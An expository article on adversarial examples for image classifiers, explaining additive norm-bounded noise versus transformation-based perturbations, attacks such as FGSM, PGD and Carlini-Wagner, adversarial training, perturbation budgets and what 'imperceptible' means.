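# Additive and Non-Additive Adversarial Perturbations, Norm Bounds and Imperceptibility

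## Adversarial examples and two ways of making them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list, correctly labels it "panda". An attacker then changes the pixels very slightly, and the classifier returns a wrong label, even though the two pictures look identical to a person. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still introduces the subject this way, more than a decade after the first experiments on neural networks.

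Attackers can make adversarial images in two broad ways. They can add noise, choosing a small change for each pixel value separately, which makes an additive perturbation. Or they can transform the image, for example by rotating it slightly, stretching part of it or shifting its colours, which makes a non-additive perturbation. Adversarial examples also exist for sound, text and malware, but most work on the two families concerns images.

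### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale picture has one number per pixel, for its brightness, and a colour picture has three, for red, green and blue. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. Ordinary image files allow 256 levels for each number, so the smallest step on this scale is 1/255. A colour picture of 200 by 200 pixels is a list of 120,000 numbers. We can treat this list as a point x in a space of 120,000 dimensions and measure the distance between two pictures in that space.

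Almost every experiment uses at least one of three labelled image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits of 784 pixels each, nearly all of them black or white. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, including ships, frogs and trucks. The version of ImageNet that most researchers use contains photographs from the web in 1,000 categories, with 1,281,167 training images (Mucsányi, Kirchhof et al., 2023, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*).

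A classifier f takes a picture x and returns a label. The classifiers in this literature are mostly neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the weights w. The loss L(w, x, y) is a number that measures how badly the network does on a picture x whose true label is y. The common cross-entropy loss is near zero when the network gives the true label a probability close to 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. Training a network means repeatedly computing the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which is a list of slopes, one per weight, and moving each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

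An attacker uses gradients as training does, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each number in the picture, the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Changing the numbers in the direction of this gradient makes the network do worse.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why a tiny change to the input can be enough to make a neural network fail. A linear model multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves every input by a small amount ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the output shifts by εmn. Each input moves by only ε, but the output shift grows with n. For weights of the same average size, the shift is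 about 150 times larger for a modest colour photograph, which has 120,000 numbers, than for an MNIST digit, which has 784. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough to fail in the same way. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, mention a possible rival explanation, which is that networks rely on features that do not match human perception.

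Computing the gradient directly requires access to the weights. Researchers therefore separate white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between; for example, the attacker might know the network's design but not its weights. Black-box access makes attacks harder, but by less than it first appears. A crude method changes each number in the input slightly, one at a time, and measures the effect on the loss. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that this takes 120,001 queries for one 200-by-200 picture. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000.

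Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. A targeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds only if the classifier returns one particular wrong label, such as "dog". An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier returns any label other than "cat".

### The first experiments

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered the effect in deep networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". A network that recognises objects well should give nearly identical pictures the same label. To test this, they took a picture and a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that made the network output that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They found a change that was hard to see for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. For 64 pictures given to AlexNet, the best-known image network of the time, the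 average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The paper shows some of the altered pictures for AlexNet, which labelled them all "ostrich".

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits, and the classifier still got about half of them right. Adversarial distortions roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. The damage therefore depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

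A picture altered to fool one network often fooled another, even one trained on entirely different pictures. Across the pairs of MNIST models in the main comparison, these examples caused errors on 2% to 87% of inputs. This property, called transfer, gives black-box attackers a second method. They can build their own network, create adversarial examples that fool it, and submit those to the real target.

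The idea of an input built to defeat a learned rule is older than deep networks. Vassilev and colleagues trace it to Kearns and Li in 1988 and to 2004 papers on evading spam filters. They credit Biggio and others with independently discovering gradient-based attacks in 2013.

A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search that Szegedy and colleagues had used with a single step along the sign of the gradient, which made attacks fast enough to run during training. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its training inputs, with their correct labels. Before adversarial training, one of their MNIST networks misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits. Afterwards, the same kind of network misclassified 17.9%. As a control, they trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size, and the error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 91%. The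 adversarially trained network was still confident in its wrong answers, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

### Threat models and the two families

An attacker without limits can always succeed, for example by replacing a picture of a panda with one of a bus. Any claim about an attack or a defence therefore depends on what the attacker may do. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) defines a threat model as a function t, where t(x) is the set of altered pictures that the attacker may submit for a picture x. An attack picks some x' from t(x) and succeeds if f(x') differs from f(x). In practice, the attacker looks for the x' in the set with the highest loss. Formally, t takes and returns sets of pictures, so the output of one threat model can be fed into another to describe, for instance, an attacker who first shifts a picture and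 then adds noise.

Security researchers generally use "threat model" in a broader sense. Mucsányi and colleagues describe an attacker by a goal, a strategy space and a state of knowledge. The set t(x) covers only the strategy space, so a full description must also state whether the attacker has white-box or black-box access and whether the attack is targeted or untargeted.

With the set in place, robust accuracy has a precise meaning: it is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack that anyone has tried within t. Adversarial training also becomes a single formula. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it for added noise; for a general threat model it reads

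min over w of the average over (x, y) of [ max over x' in t(x) of L(w, x', y) ].

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by altering a picture in a permitted way. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep this loss low. If the true inner maximum is small, no permitted alteration can fool the network on that picture. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it with several gradient steps per picture. With T steps, each round of training takes about T + 1 times as much computation as usual.

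In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported robust accuracies of over 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against white-box attacks. They believed these were the first results at that level against such a broad set of attacks. Such figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack can only lower them. Vassilev and colleagues describe many published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. They still consider it an open problem to resist such attacks without losing accuracy on ordinary inputs.

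The two families are two ways of filling in t(x). In the additive family the attacker submits

x' = x + δ, where ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is a list of noise values as long as the picture itself, ‖δ‖ is a norm (a measure of the noise's overall size), and ε is the budget. The pictures that satisfy the condition form a norm ball around x. The most common norm simply takes the largest change to any one pixel value, and for that norm Jordan and colleagues give 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10 as typical budgets. In the non-additive family the attacker submits

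x' = T(x; θ), where θ lies within fixed limits.

T is a transformation and θ is the list of numbers that controls it. For a rotation, θ is an angle, which Jordan and colleagues limit to 7.5 degrees in either direction. For a flow field, which specifies where in the original picture to sample each new pixel, θ is a pair of small displacements per pixel. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the attacker chooses 3,072 numbers when adding noise, 2,048 when setting a flow field and one when rotating.

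Subtracting x from T(x; θ) always yields some δ, so the second formula can always be rewritten as the first. The definitions therefore differ in which quantity they limit, δ or θ. If a picture of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. δ then has the largest possible magnitude at every pixel, while θ is a shift of only one pixel. The effect is less extreme in photographs, but Jordan and colleagues note that a small shift is nearly invisible and still changes the picture by a large pixel distance, far beyond the limits normally placed on additive noise.

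In an early paper, Goodfellow and colleagues mention that "rotating x by a small angle" also produces adversarial examples. They appear to mean rotating the vector of pixel values in its high-dimensional space, not tilting the picture.

### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Neither formula involves human perception, and the definition of an adversarial example need not either. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) define the term broadly in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, as any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) argues that requiring adversarial examples to be imperceptible would make it logically impossible to create one for a human, because changing what a person takes a picture to show means changing what that person perceives.

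Still, most papers claim that people will not notice the change, which can mean at least three things that Gilmer and colleagues distinguish. An altered picture is indistinguishable if a person who compares it with the original cannot tell which is which. It is unsuspicious if a person who sees only the altered picture does not notice the tampering. It is label-preserving if a person would still give it the original label, however obvious the change. (Gilmer and colleagues call the last two "non-suspicious" and "content-preserving", and preserving content can require more than preserving the label. For example, a picture of a particular person must still show that person.) Testing the first requires showing people both pictures side by side, testing the second requires showing them the altered one alone, and testing the third only requires asking someone to name what is in the altered picture.

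Converting a colour photograph of a cat to black and white preserves the label, since everyone still calls it a cat. The change fails the test of indistinguishability, because anyone who saw the two versions together could tell them apart. It probably passes as unsuspicious, since black-and-white photographs are common. Some real attackers do not need their changes to be indistinguishable either. Gilmer and colleagues describe pirates who stream a pay-per-view boxing match and crop or re-film the video to get past automatic copyright filters. Viewers can see the alteration but do not mind, as long as they can follow the fight.

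Indistinguishability is the strictest of the three properties, and a picture that has it will normally have the other two. Those two, preserving the label and raising no suspicion, are independent of each other. An untouched photograph of a dog, sent in place of the cat, would raise no suspicion but would not preserve the label, while heavy speckle over the cat would preserve the label but look like tampering.

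"Unsuspicious" is also the hardest to define, because it depends on what the viewer expects to see. In *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) point out that there is no universal notion of it, and that attacks on physical objects typically aim to be unsuspicious while accepting that people may perceive the change. They tie suspicion to attention, so their proposal permits much larger noise in the background of a picture than in the foreground, provided that the background does not start to attract attention.

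Terminology varies between papers. The survey *SoK* (2024) defines indistinguishability using a judge who sees a single image and returns 0 or 1, which is closer to "unsuspicious" as defined above. Jordan and colleagues call small rotations "imperceivable", but a viewer comparing both images would surely notice a tilt of 7.5 degrees. Additive perturbations don't guarantee imperceptibility in the strictest sense either. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST with changes of up to a quarter of the full range from blank paper to ink, and claimed that people could read the resulting digits without difficulty, which is a claim about labels.

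Claims of imperceptibility can also be wrong. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for showing altered images to human raters, examined unrestricted attacks, which change an image without a pixel-norm limit, for example by recolouring it or editing it with a generative model. Earlier papers had presented such attacks as imperceptible, but the raters could easily tell the altered images from authentic ones.

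## Adding noise inside an l-infinity or l2 ball

The budget ε of an additive attack limits the size of the noise δ, and the norm used to measure that size determines what the noise can look like. Some norms let the attacker change every value in the picture slightly, while others let the attacker change a few values a lot and leave most of the picture alone. The norm also determines which noise does the most damage and how an algorithm should search for it.

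### Four ways to measure noise

Let δ₁, …, δₙ be the noise values, one for each of the n numbers in the picture. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists l0, l2 and l-infinity as the three widely used measures of the noise's size. Some newer attacks use l1.

- The l-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. With a budget of ε, the attacker may change every value by up to ε at the same time.
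- The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The sum of squares is the total energy of the noise, which the attacker may spread thinly or concentrate.
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + … + |δₙ|.
- The l0 "norm" counts changes and ignores their size. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel whose red, green and blue values all change counts once.

The l1, l2 and l-infinity norms belong to one family, ‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p), with p equal to 1, 2 and infinity. As p grows, large individual changes count for more relative to small ones. Changing one value by 10 grey levels gives the same l1 norm as changing ten values by one level each, and the same l2 norm as changing a hundred values by one level each. Under l-infinity, an attacker who changes one value by 10 levels can change all the others by 10 levels without increasing the norm.

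CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, and the following table shows what three budgets from the literature buy there.

| Budget on CIFAR-10 | Spread evenly over all values | Concentrated on one value |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 8/255 | 8 grey levels each | 8 grey levels |
| l2, 0.5 | about 2.3 grey levels each | 127 grey levels |
| l1, 4 | about 0.33 grey levels each | 255 grey levels, on up to four values |

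An l1 attacker can't spread the noise evenly over every pixel of a stored image. Each pixel would change by a third of a grey level, which an image file can't store, and rounding would erase the noise. The attacker therefore has to concentrate it in fewer pixels.

For a perturbation δ with n values, the two norms satisfy ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞. Noise that changes all 3,072 values by the full l-infinity budget of 8/255 has an l2 size of 8/255 × √3072 ≈ 1.74, about three and a half times the l2 budget of 0.5. Changing a single value by 127/255 stays within the l2 budget but exceeds the l-infinity budget almost sixteenfold. Neither ball contains the other, so a model that resists every attack in one may still fail in the other.

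The conversion also depends on image size. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so an l-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an l2 distance of up to 12.2. An l2 budget of 0.5 therefore allows a much smaller average change per pixel on that photograph than on a CIFAR-10 image.

### The worst noise for a linear model

For a linear model, we can calculate the most damaging noise exactly. Suppose the model computes a score s = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ and returns one label if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Adding noise δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. If the score is positive, the attacker wants to make this sum as negative as possible while keeping δ inside the ball.

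Under l-infinity, the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently, so the best choice is to move every value by the full ε against the sign of its weight: δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). The score then falls by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), which is ε times the l1 norm of w.

Under l2, the change in score equals ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between w and δ. The cosine is lowest, at −1, when δ points directly away from w. The noise that lowers the score most is therefore δ = −εw/‖w‖₂, which lowers it by ε‖w‖₂. It changes values with large weights more than values with small weights.

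Under l1, each unit of noise on value i lowers the score by |wᵢ|. The attacker lowers the score most by putting all the noise on the value with the largest weight, which reduces the score by ε · max |wᵢ|.

In each case the drop is ε times the dual norm of the weights w. If the noise is bounded in the lp norm, the dual is the lq norm, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so l1 and l-infinity are duals of each other and l2 is its own dual. Dividing the score by the dual norm of w gives the size of the smallest noise that brings the score to zero, and slightly more noise in the same direction changes the label.

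Take w = (2, −1, 1) and x = (0.3, 0.4, 0.1). The score is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. The l1 norm of w is 4, its l2 norm is √6 ≈ 2.45 and its largest entry is 2. The smallest noise that brings the score to zero therefore has size 0.3/4 = 0.075 in l-infinity, 0.3/2.45 = 0.122 in l2 and 0.3/2 = 0.15 in l1.

| Norm the attacker minimizes | Noise δ | l-infinity size | l2 size | l1 size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
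| l-infinity | (−0.075, 0.075, −0.075) | 0.075 | 0.130 | 0.225 |
| l2 | (−0.1, 0.05, −0.05) | 0.1 | 0.122 | 0.2 |
| l1 | (−0.15, 0, 0) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

All three noises bring the score to exactly zero, and each is the smallest of the three only in the norm it was built for.

The differences grow with the number of values, n. If all n weights have size m, the score falls by εmn under l-infinity, εm√n under l2 and εm under l1. The growth with n that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used to explain adversarial examples is strongest for l-infinity noise. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 values, the l-infinity attacker lowers the score 3,072 times as much as the l1 attacker, and the l2 attacker lowers it about 55 times as much.

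Goodfellow and colleagues tested the l-infinity result on logistic regression, a linear classifier, which they used to separate handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits with the worst noise of size 0.25. That noise is the sign pattern of the weights, and they say a person would not readily connect it with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

A neural network is not linear, but near a given picture its loss changes roughly as a linear function would, with the gradient in place of w. Researchers disagree about how rough this approximation is. Many networks consist of a huge number of linear pieces joined at creases. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the pieces along straight lines away from a picture and found that the picture and its adversarial version lie on different pieces, with significantly more creases in the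 adversarial direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

Carlini and Wagner tracked the network's raw score for the wrong label along the line from the original picture to the adversarial one, for the first 1,000 test pictures of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible, since a path with many slight bends can still be almost straight overall. The score is not exactly linear, but an attacker only needs the gradient to point in a useful direction for a short distance.

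### The fast gradient sign method

The fast gradient sign method, the single-step attack that Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, applies the l-infinity solution to a network as if the network were linear. The attacker computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the picture, keeps only the sign of each entry, multiplies by ε and adds the result to the picture:

x' = x + ε · sign(g).

The sign is positive here because the attacker wants to raise the loss, whereas in the linear example the attacker wanted to lower a score. The attacker then clips any values below 0 or above 1 back into the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the desired wrong label and subtracts the signs instead of adding them.

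The l2 version replaces sign(g) with g/‖g‖₂, so that the whole step has l2 length ε. Kurakin and others called it the "Fast Gradient L2" method, according to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018). They also reported that the sign method's error rate on ImageNet stayed between about 63% and 69% for perturbation limits from 2 to 32 grey levels. Raising the limit sixteenfold barely helped the attacker, probably because the gradient describes the slope at the starting point, and a long step leaves the region where that slope is a good approximation.

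Targeted attacks show the same weakness. When Carlini and Wagner chose the target label at random from the wrong labels and set no limit on the size of the perturbation, the sign method succeeded on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. A version that took many small steps succeeded on at least 99% of the images in each dataset.

### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the many-step attack that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues used for training and testing. It works as follows:

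1. Start from a random point in the norm ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a small step of size α. For l-infinity the step is α · sign(g), and for l2 it is α · g/‖g‖₂.
3. If the total noise now exceeds the budget, project it, which means replacing it with the nearest noise that satisfies the budget. Keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times. If there is computing time left, start again from another random point and keep the result with the highest loss.

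The word "descent" is a convention from optimization. The attacker is climbing the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.

The projection differs between norms. Suppose the noise after some step is (0.12, −0.04, 0.03), which has an l2 norm of 0.13 and an l1 norm of 0.19.

| Norm and budget | Rule for projecting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.05 | Cut each value back to the range from −ε to ε | (0.05, −0.04, 0.03) |
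| l2, 0.065 | Shrink all values by the same factor | (0.06, −0.02, 0.015) |
| l1, 0.10 | Reduce every magnitude by the same amount, stopping at zero | (0.09, −0.01, 0) |
| l0, one value | Keep the largest change and delete the rest | (0.12, 0, 0) |

The l-infinity rule caps large values and leaves small ones alone. The l2 rule shrinks all values by the same factor, which preserves the pattern. The l1 rule removes the smallest changes first, so l1 attacks tend to leave most of a picture untouched. The amount it subtracts, 0.03 in this example, is the amount needed to bring the total down to the budget, and a computer finds it with a short search.

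Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network against an attack that took 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, the attack took 7 steps of 2 grey levels within a budget of 8. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball from the centre and still change direction on the way.

The extra steps matter most against a network that already has some resistance. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified 56.1% of pictures correctly under the one-step sign method, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. They also found that at large budgets, training on one-step examples gave no robustness against PGD, because the network learned only to recognize the narrow set of examples that the sign method produces.

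### Why gradient search comes close to the worst case

Gradient ascent usually risks getting stuck at a local maximum of the loss when a much higher one exists elsewhere. To look for higher maxima, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the ball around each one. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

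The searches ended at points about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss dropped partway between them. The ball thus contains many separate local maxima with almost the same loss, so an attacker does nearly as well at one as at another. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. They acknowledged that an isolated, much higher maximum might exist, but they did not find one in 100,000 restarts.

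Later attacks provide an independent check on the original robustness tests. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) lists the robust accuracy originally claimed for several models beside the lowest figure obtained since. Robust accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.0% for the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, and from 44.7% to 44.0% for their CIFAR-10 model. Two other CIFAR-10 models, one of them trained against l2 noise, lost 3.0 and 1.5 points. The original tests had therefore come close to the strongest attacks known by 2021, at least for adversarially trained models.

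Gradient search works far less well for rotations, and it can also fail for additive noise when the gradient is useless. Defensive distillation, which had reportedly cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%, worked by making the gradient useless. The defender trains the network with its raw scores divided by a constant such as 100, so the network learns to produce much larger scores. The defender then removes the division. Carlini and Wagner found that the average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. At that size, the network gives its chosen label a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, and ordinary attacks fail. Carlini and Wagner changed the function that the attack follows and found an adversarial example for every picture they tried.

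### Searching for the smallest noise

PGD fixes the budget and looks for the highest loss. The attack by Carlini and Wagner reverses the problem: it fixes the outcome and looks for the smallest noise. For a chosen wrong label t, the attacker wants to

minimize ‖δ‖ such that the network labels x + δ as t, and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1.

A computer can't easily solve this directly, because the label jumps from one category to another and gives no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace the condition on the label with a smoother quantity. The network produces a raw score Z for each label, called a logit, before it converts these scores to probabilities. They define

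f(x') = max( largest logit among the other labels − logit of t, −κ ).

When κ is zero, f is positive while another label scores higher than t, and falls to zero when t matches the highest score. With a larger κ, the attack continues until t scores higher than every other label by κ. The network misclassifies the resulting examples with high confidence, and they transfer better to other networks.

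The attacker then minimizes a weighted sum, ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where the constant c controls how much changing the label matters relative to keeping the noise small. If c is too small, the attack fails to change the label, and if it is too large, the attack uses more noise than necessary. In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and above 1 it always succeeded but found worse solutions. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works by binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates. In their comparison of methods, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 gradient steps in each.

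The attacker must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping values after every step can interfere with optimizers that use momentum. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel of the altered picture as ½(tanh(uᵢ) + 1) and search over uᵢ. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every pixel lies between 0 and 1. They then round to whole grey levels and, if the rounding spoils the attack, repair it by adjusting one value at a time.

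Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. The usual cross-entropy loss does poorly because its slope is tiny near the original image, around 2⁻²⁰ on average, and about half a million times steeper near the adversarial one. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large once the search nears the adversarial image. Logits change at a steadier rate and keep a usable slope on a distilled network.

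Gradient descent works poorly on the l-infinity norm because the norm depends only on the largest change. Each step reduces that change while others grow, so the search oscillates. Carlini and Wagner therefore penalize every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% each time the attack succeeds with every change below it. For the l0 norm, which gives no gradient to follow, they run the l2 attack, find the pixel that contributes least to the result, permanently restore it to its original value, and repeat until the attack fails.

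These attacks succeeded on every picture tested, with very small changes. For random target labels on CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.33 for the l2 attack and 0.013 (about 3 grey levels) for the l-infinity attack. On ImageNet, an untargeted l2 attack needed a distance of only 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, an earlier method that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary. Each of these ImageNet pictures contains 268,203 values, and an l2 distance of 0.32 is enough to change about 6,700 of them, or 2.5%, by one grey level each.

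### Fixed budgets and minimum distances

A fixed-budget attack tests whether an attacker can fool the model on a picture with noise of size at most ε, while a minimum-distance attack estimates how much noise the attacker needs. Suppose the smallest successful noise for five pictures has l2 sizes of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3. The robust accuracy is then 3 out of 5 at a budget of 0.5 and 1 out of 5 at a budget of 1.0. The same five sizes give the robust accuracy at any other budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack would need a new run for each one.

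Fixed-budget attacks need less computation. They suit adversarial training, whose formula already contains a maximum over a fixed set, and defenders who have a specific limit in mind. Minimum-distance attacks are better suited to comparing models, because testing at a single budget can miss differences that appear at a slightly larger or smaller one. However, they need more computation because the search for c has to run separately for every picture.

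Pintor and colleagues combined the two in an attack that takes PGD steps inside a ball and resizes the ball between steps. Until it finds an adversarial example, it estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between the true label's score and the highest other score by the dual norm of the gradient. This is the same calculation as 0.3/4 in the linear example. After the first success, it shrinks the ball slightly when the network misclassifies the current picture and enlarges it slightly when it doesn't, with the adjustments getting smaller over time. In almost every test on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it found noise at least as small as competing attacks did. It was clearly faster for l0, l1 and l-infinity, and about as fast as the best existing attacks for l2.

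A weak minimum-distance attack, like a weak fixed-budget attack, makes the model look more robust than it is, because it returns larger noise than necessary.

### How researchers chose the budgets

The standard perturbation budgets come from arguments about sensors and labels, and from habit. Goodfellow and colleagues began with the precision of the data. An ordinary image file discards differences smaller than one grey level, so a classifier should not react to them. Their ImageNet demonstration used ε = 0.007, which is one grey level after the network rescales the image.

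For MNIST, they reasoned instead that nearly every pixel in a digit represents either ink or no ink, so the classifier should tolerate changes within a range of width 0.5, or 0.25 in either direction. Mądry and colleagues used a slightly larger budget of 0.3. They also pointed out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any digit into the same uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. Shaham and others had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which Mądry and colleagues took as evidence that testing with the one-step method alone is unreliable.

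The argument from ink has no counterpart for colour photographs. Mądry and colleagues wanted the permitted set to capture pictures that look similar, and used an l-infinity budget of 8 grey levels on CIFAR-10. Later researchers kept the number to make their results comparable. The models that Pintor and colleagues tested in 2021 were claimed to be robust at these same l-infinity budgets, and at l2 budgets of 1.5 on MNIST and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Whether people can see noise of these sizes has to be tested separately.

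In his lecture *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) called it a common misconception that the noise has to be imperceptible. To test a classifier on a new picture, researchers need its correct label, and asking people to label every attacked picture is slow and expensive. A norm ball avoids this, because every picture close enough to a labelled one should have the same label. On this view, the radius ε should be as large as possible without changing the correct label, since a larger ball tests the classifier on more pictures. Goodfellow described the norm ball as a "toy game" for basic research, not a model of real attacks.

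The same reasoning led him to prefer l-infinity to l2. He compared distances between MNIST digits of different classes with the distance between a digit and a noisy copy of itself. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 clearly readable but moved it 4.8 in l2, while the nearest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were only 2.83 apart. An l2 ball large enough to include the harmless noise would therefore also include pictures of the wrong digit. In l-infinity, the noise measures 0.3 and the nearest pair of different digits are 0.76 apart, so a ball can include the noise without reaching a different digit. An l2 budget of moderate size also lets the attacker erase a stroke completely, which an l-infinity budget prevents.

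His figures also show that the usual l2 budget for MNIST, 1.5, is just large enough to make perfect robust accuracy impossible. The point halfway between that 4 and that 9 lies only 1.42 from each, so balls of radius 1.5 around them overlap, and no classifier can be correct on the overlap for both digits. This affects few digits. Balls of radius 0.3 in l-infinity do not overlap for the closest pair he lists. Goodfellow limited his conclusion to recognizing objects in pictures, and noted that l0 and l1 can do better in other examples.

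### Norms between l1 and l2

Researchers mostly choose p from a short list, and until recently nobody had systematically measured the effects of the values in between. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested values of p from 1 to 2 on nine network designs and four datasets of colour images. They measured how sparse the noise was (how far a few values dominated it) and how smooth it was (how little it changed when blurred). Both are stand-ins for how noticeable the noise is.

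The linear derivation shows why p should matter. For any p above 1, the worst noise for a linear model changes each value by an amount proportional to |wᵢ| raised to the power 1/(p − 1). At p = 2, the sizes of the changes are proportional to the sizes of the weights. At p = 1.5, they are proportional to the squares of the weights, so for w = (2, −1, 1) the first value changes four times as much as each of the others. As p approaches 1, the noise concentrates on the value with the largest weight, and as p grows towards infinity, the changes become equal in size. The attack that Duhme and colleagues used for p above 1 solves this linear problem at every step, subject to the pixel limits.

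The same numerical budget is not equally strong in different norms, so Duhme and colleagues tuned the budget separately for every norm, model and dataset until accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at around p = 1.4. Sparsity generally fell as p rose, but it peaked at about 1.3 rather than at 1, even though l1 is usually associated with sparse noise. The best compromise between smoothness and sparsity lay between 1.3 and 1.5. It was around 1.3 for convolutional networks and mostly 1.4 to 1.5 for transformers, which varied more.

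The surprising peak is partly due to the software, because Duhme and colleagues had to use one algorithm at exactly p = 1 and another for everything above it. The noise was noticeably less sparse at p = 1 than at p = 1.01, and such a small change in the norm can hardly explain the difference. The result for intermediate norms rests on a single algorithm, so it is easier to trust than the claim that l1 is not the sparsest choice. Near p = 1, successful attacks had to alter a much larger share of the pixels when the models were adversarially trained.

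### Do l1 attacks need large changes?

An l1 budget of 4 lets an attacker change four values in a CIFAR-10 picture from one extreme to the other, and l1 attacks tend to produce a few conspicuous changes. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, investigated whether the attacks depend on such changes. They kept the l1 budget and added an l-infinity limit, which caps the change to any one value, then tightened the cap in steps from no cap to 2 grey levels.

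For ordinary models, the large changes were mostly unnecessary. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, a cap of 32 grey levels or fewer preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success rate. At the tightest cap that met this standard, the median attack kept 97% of its original success rate, its largest change fell by 80%, and the noise was effectively spread over nearly three times as many values. In one ImageNet test, a cap of 4 grey levels lowered the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

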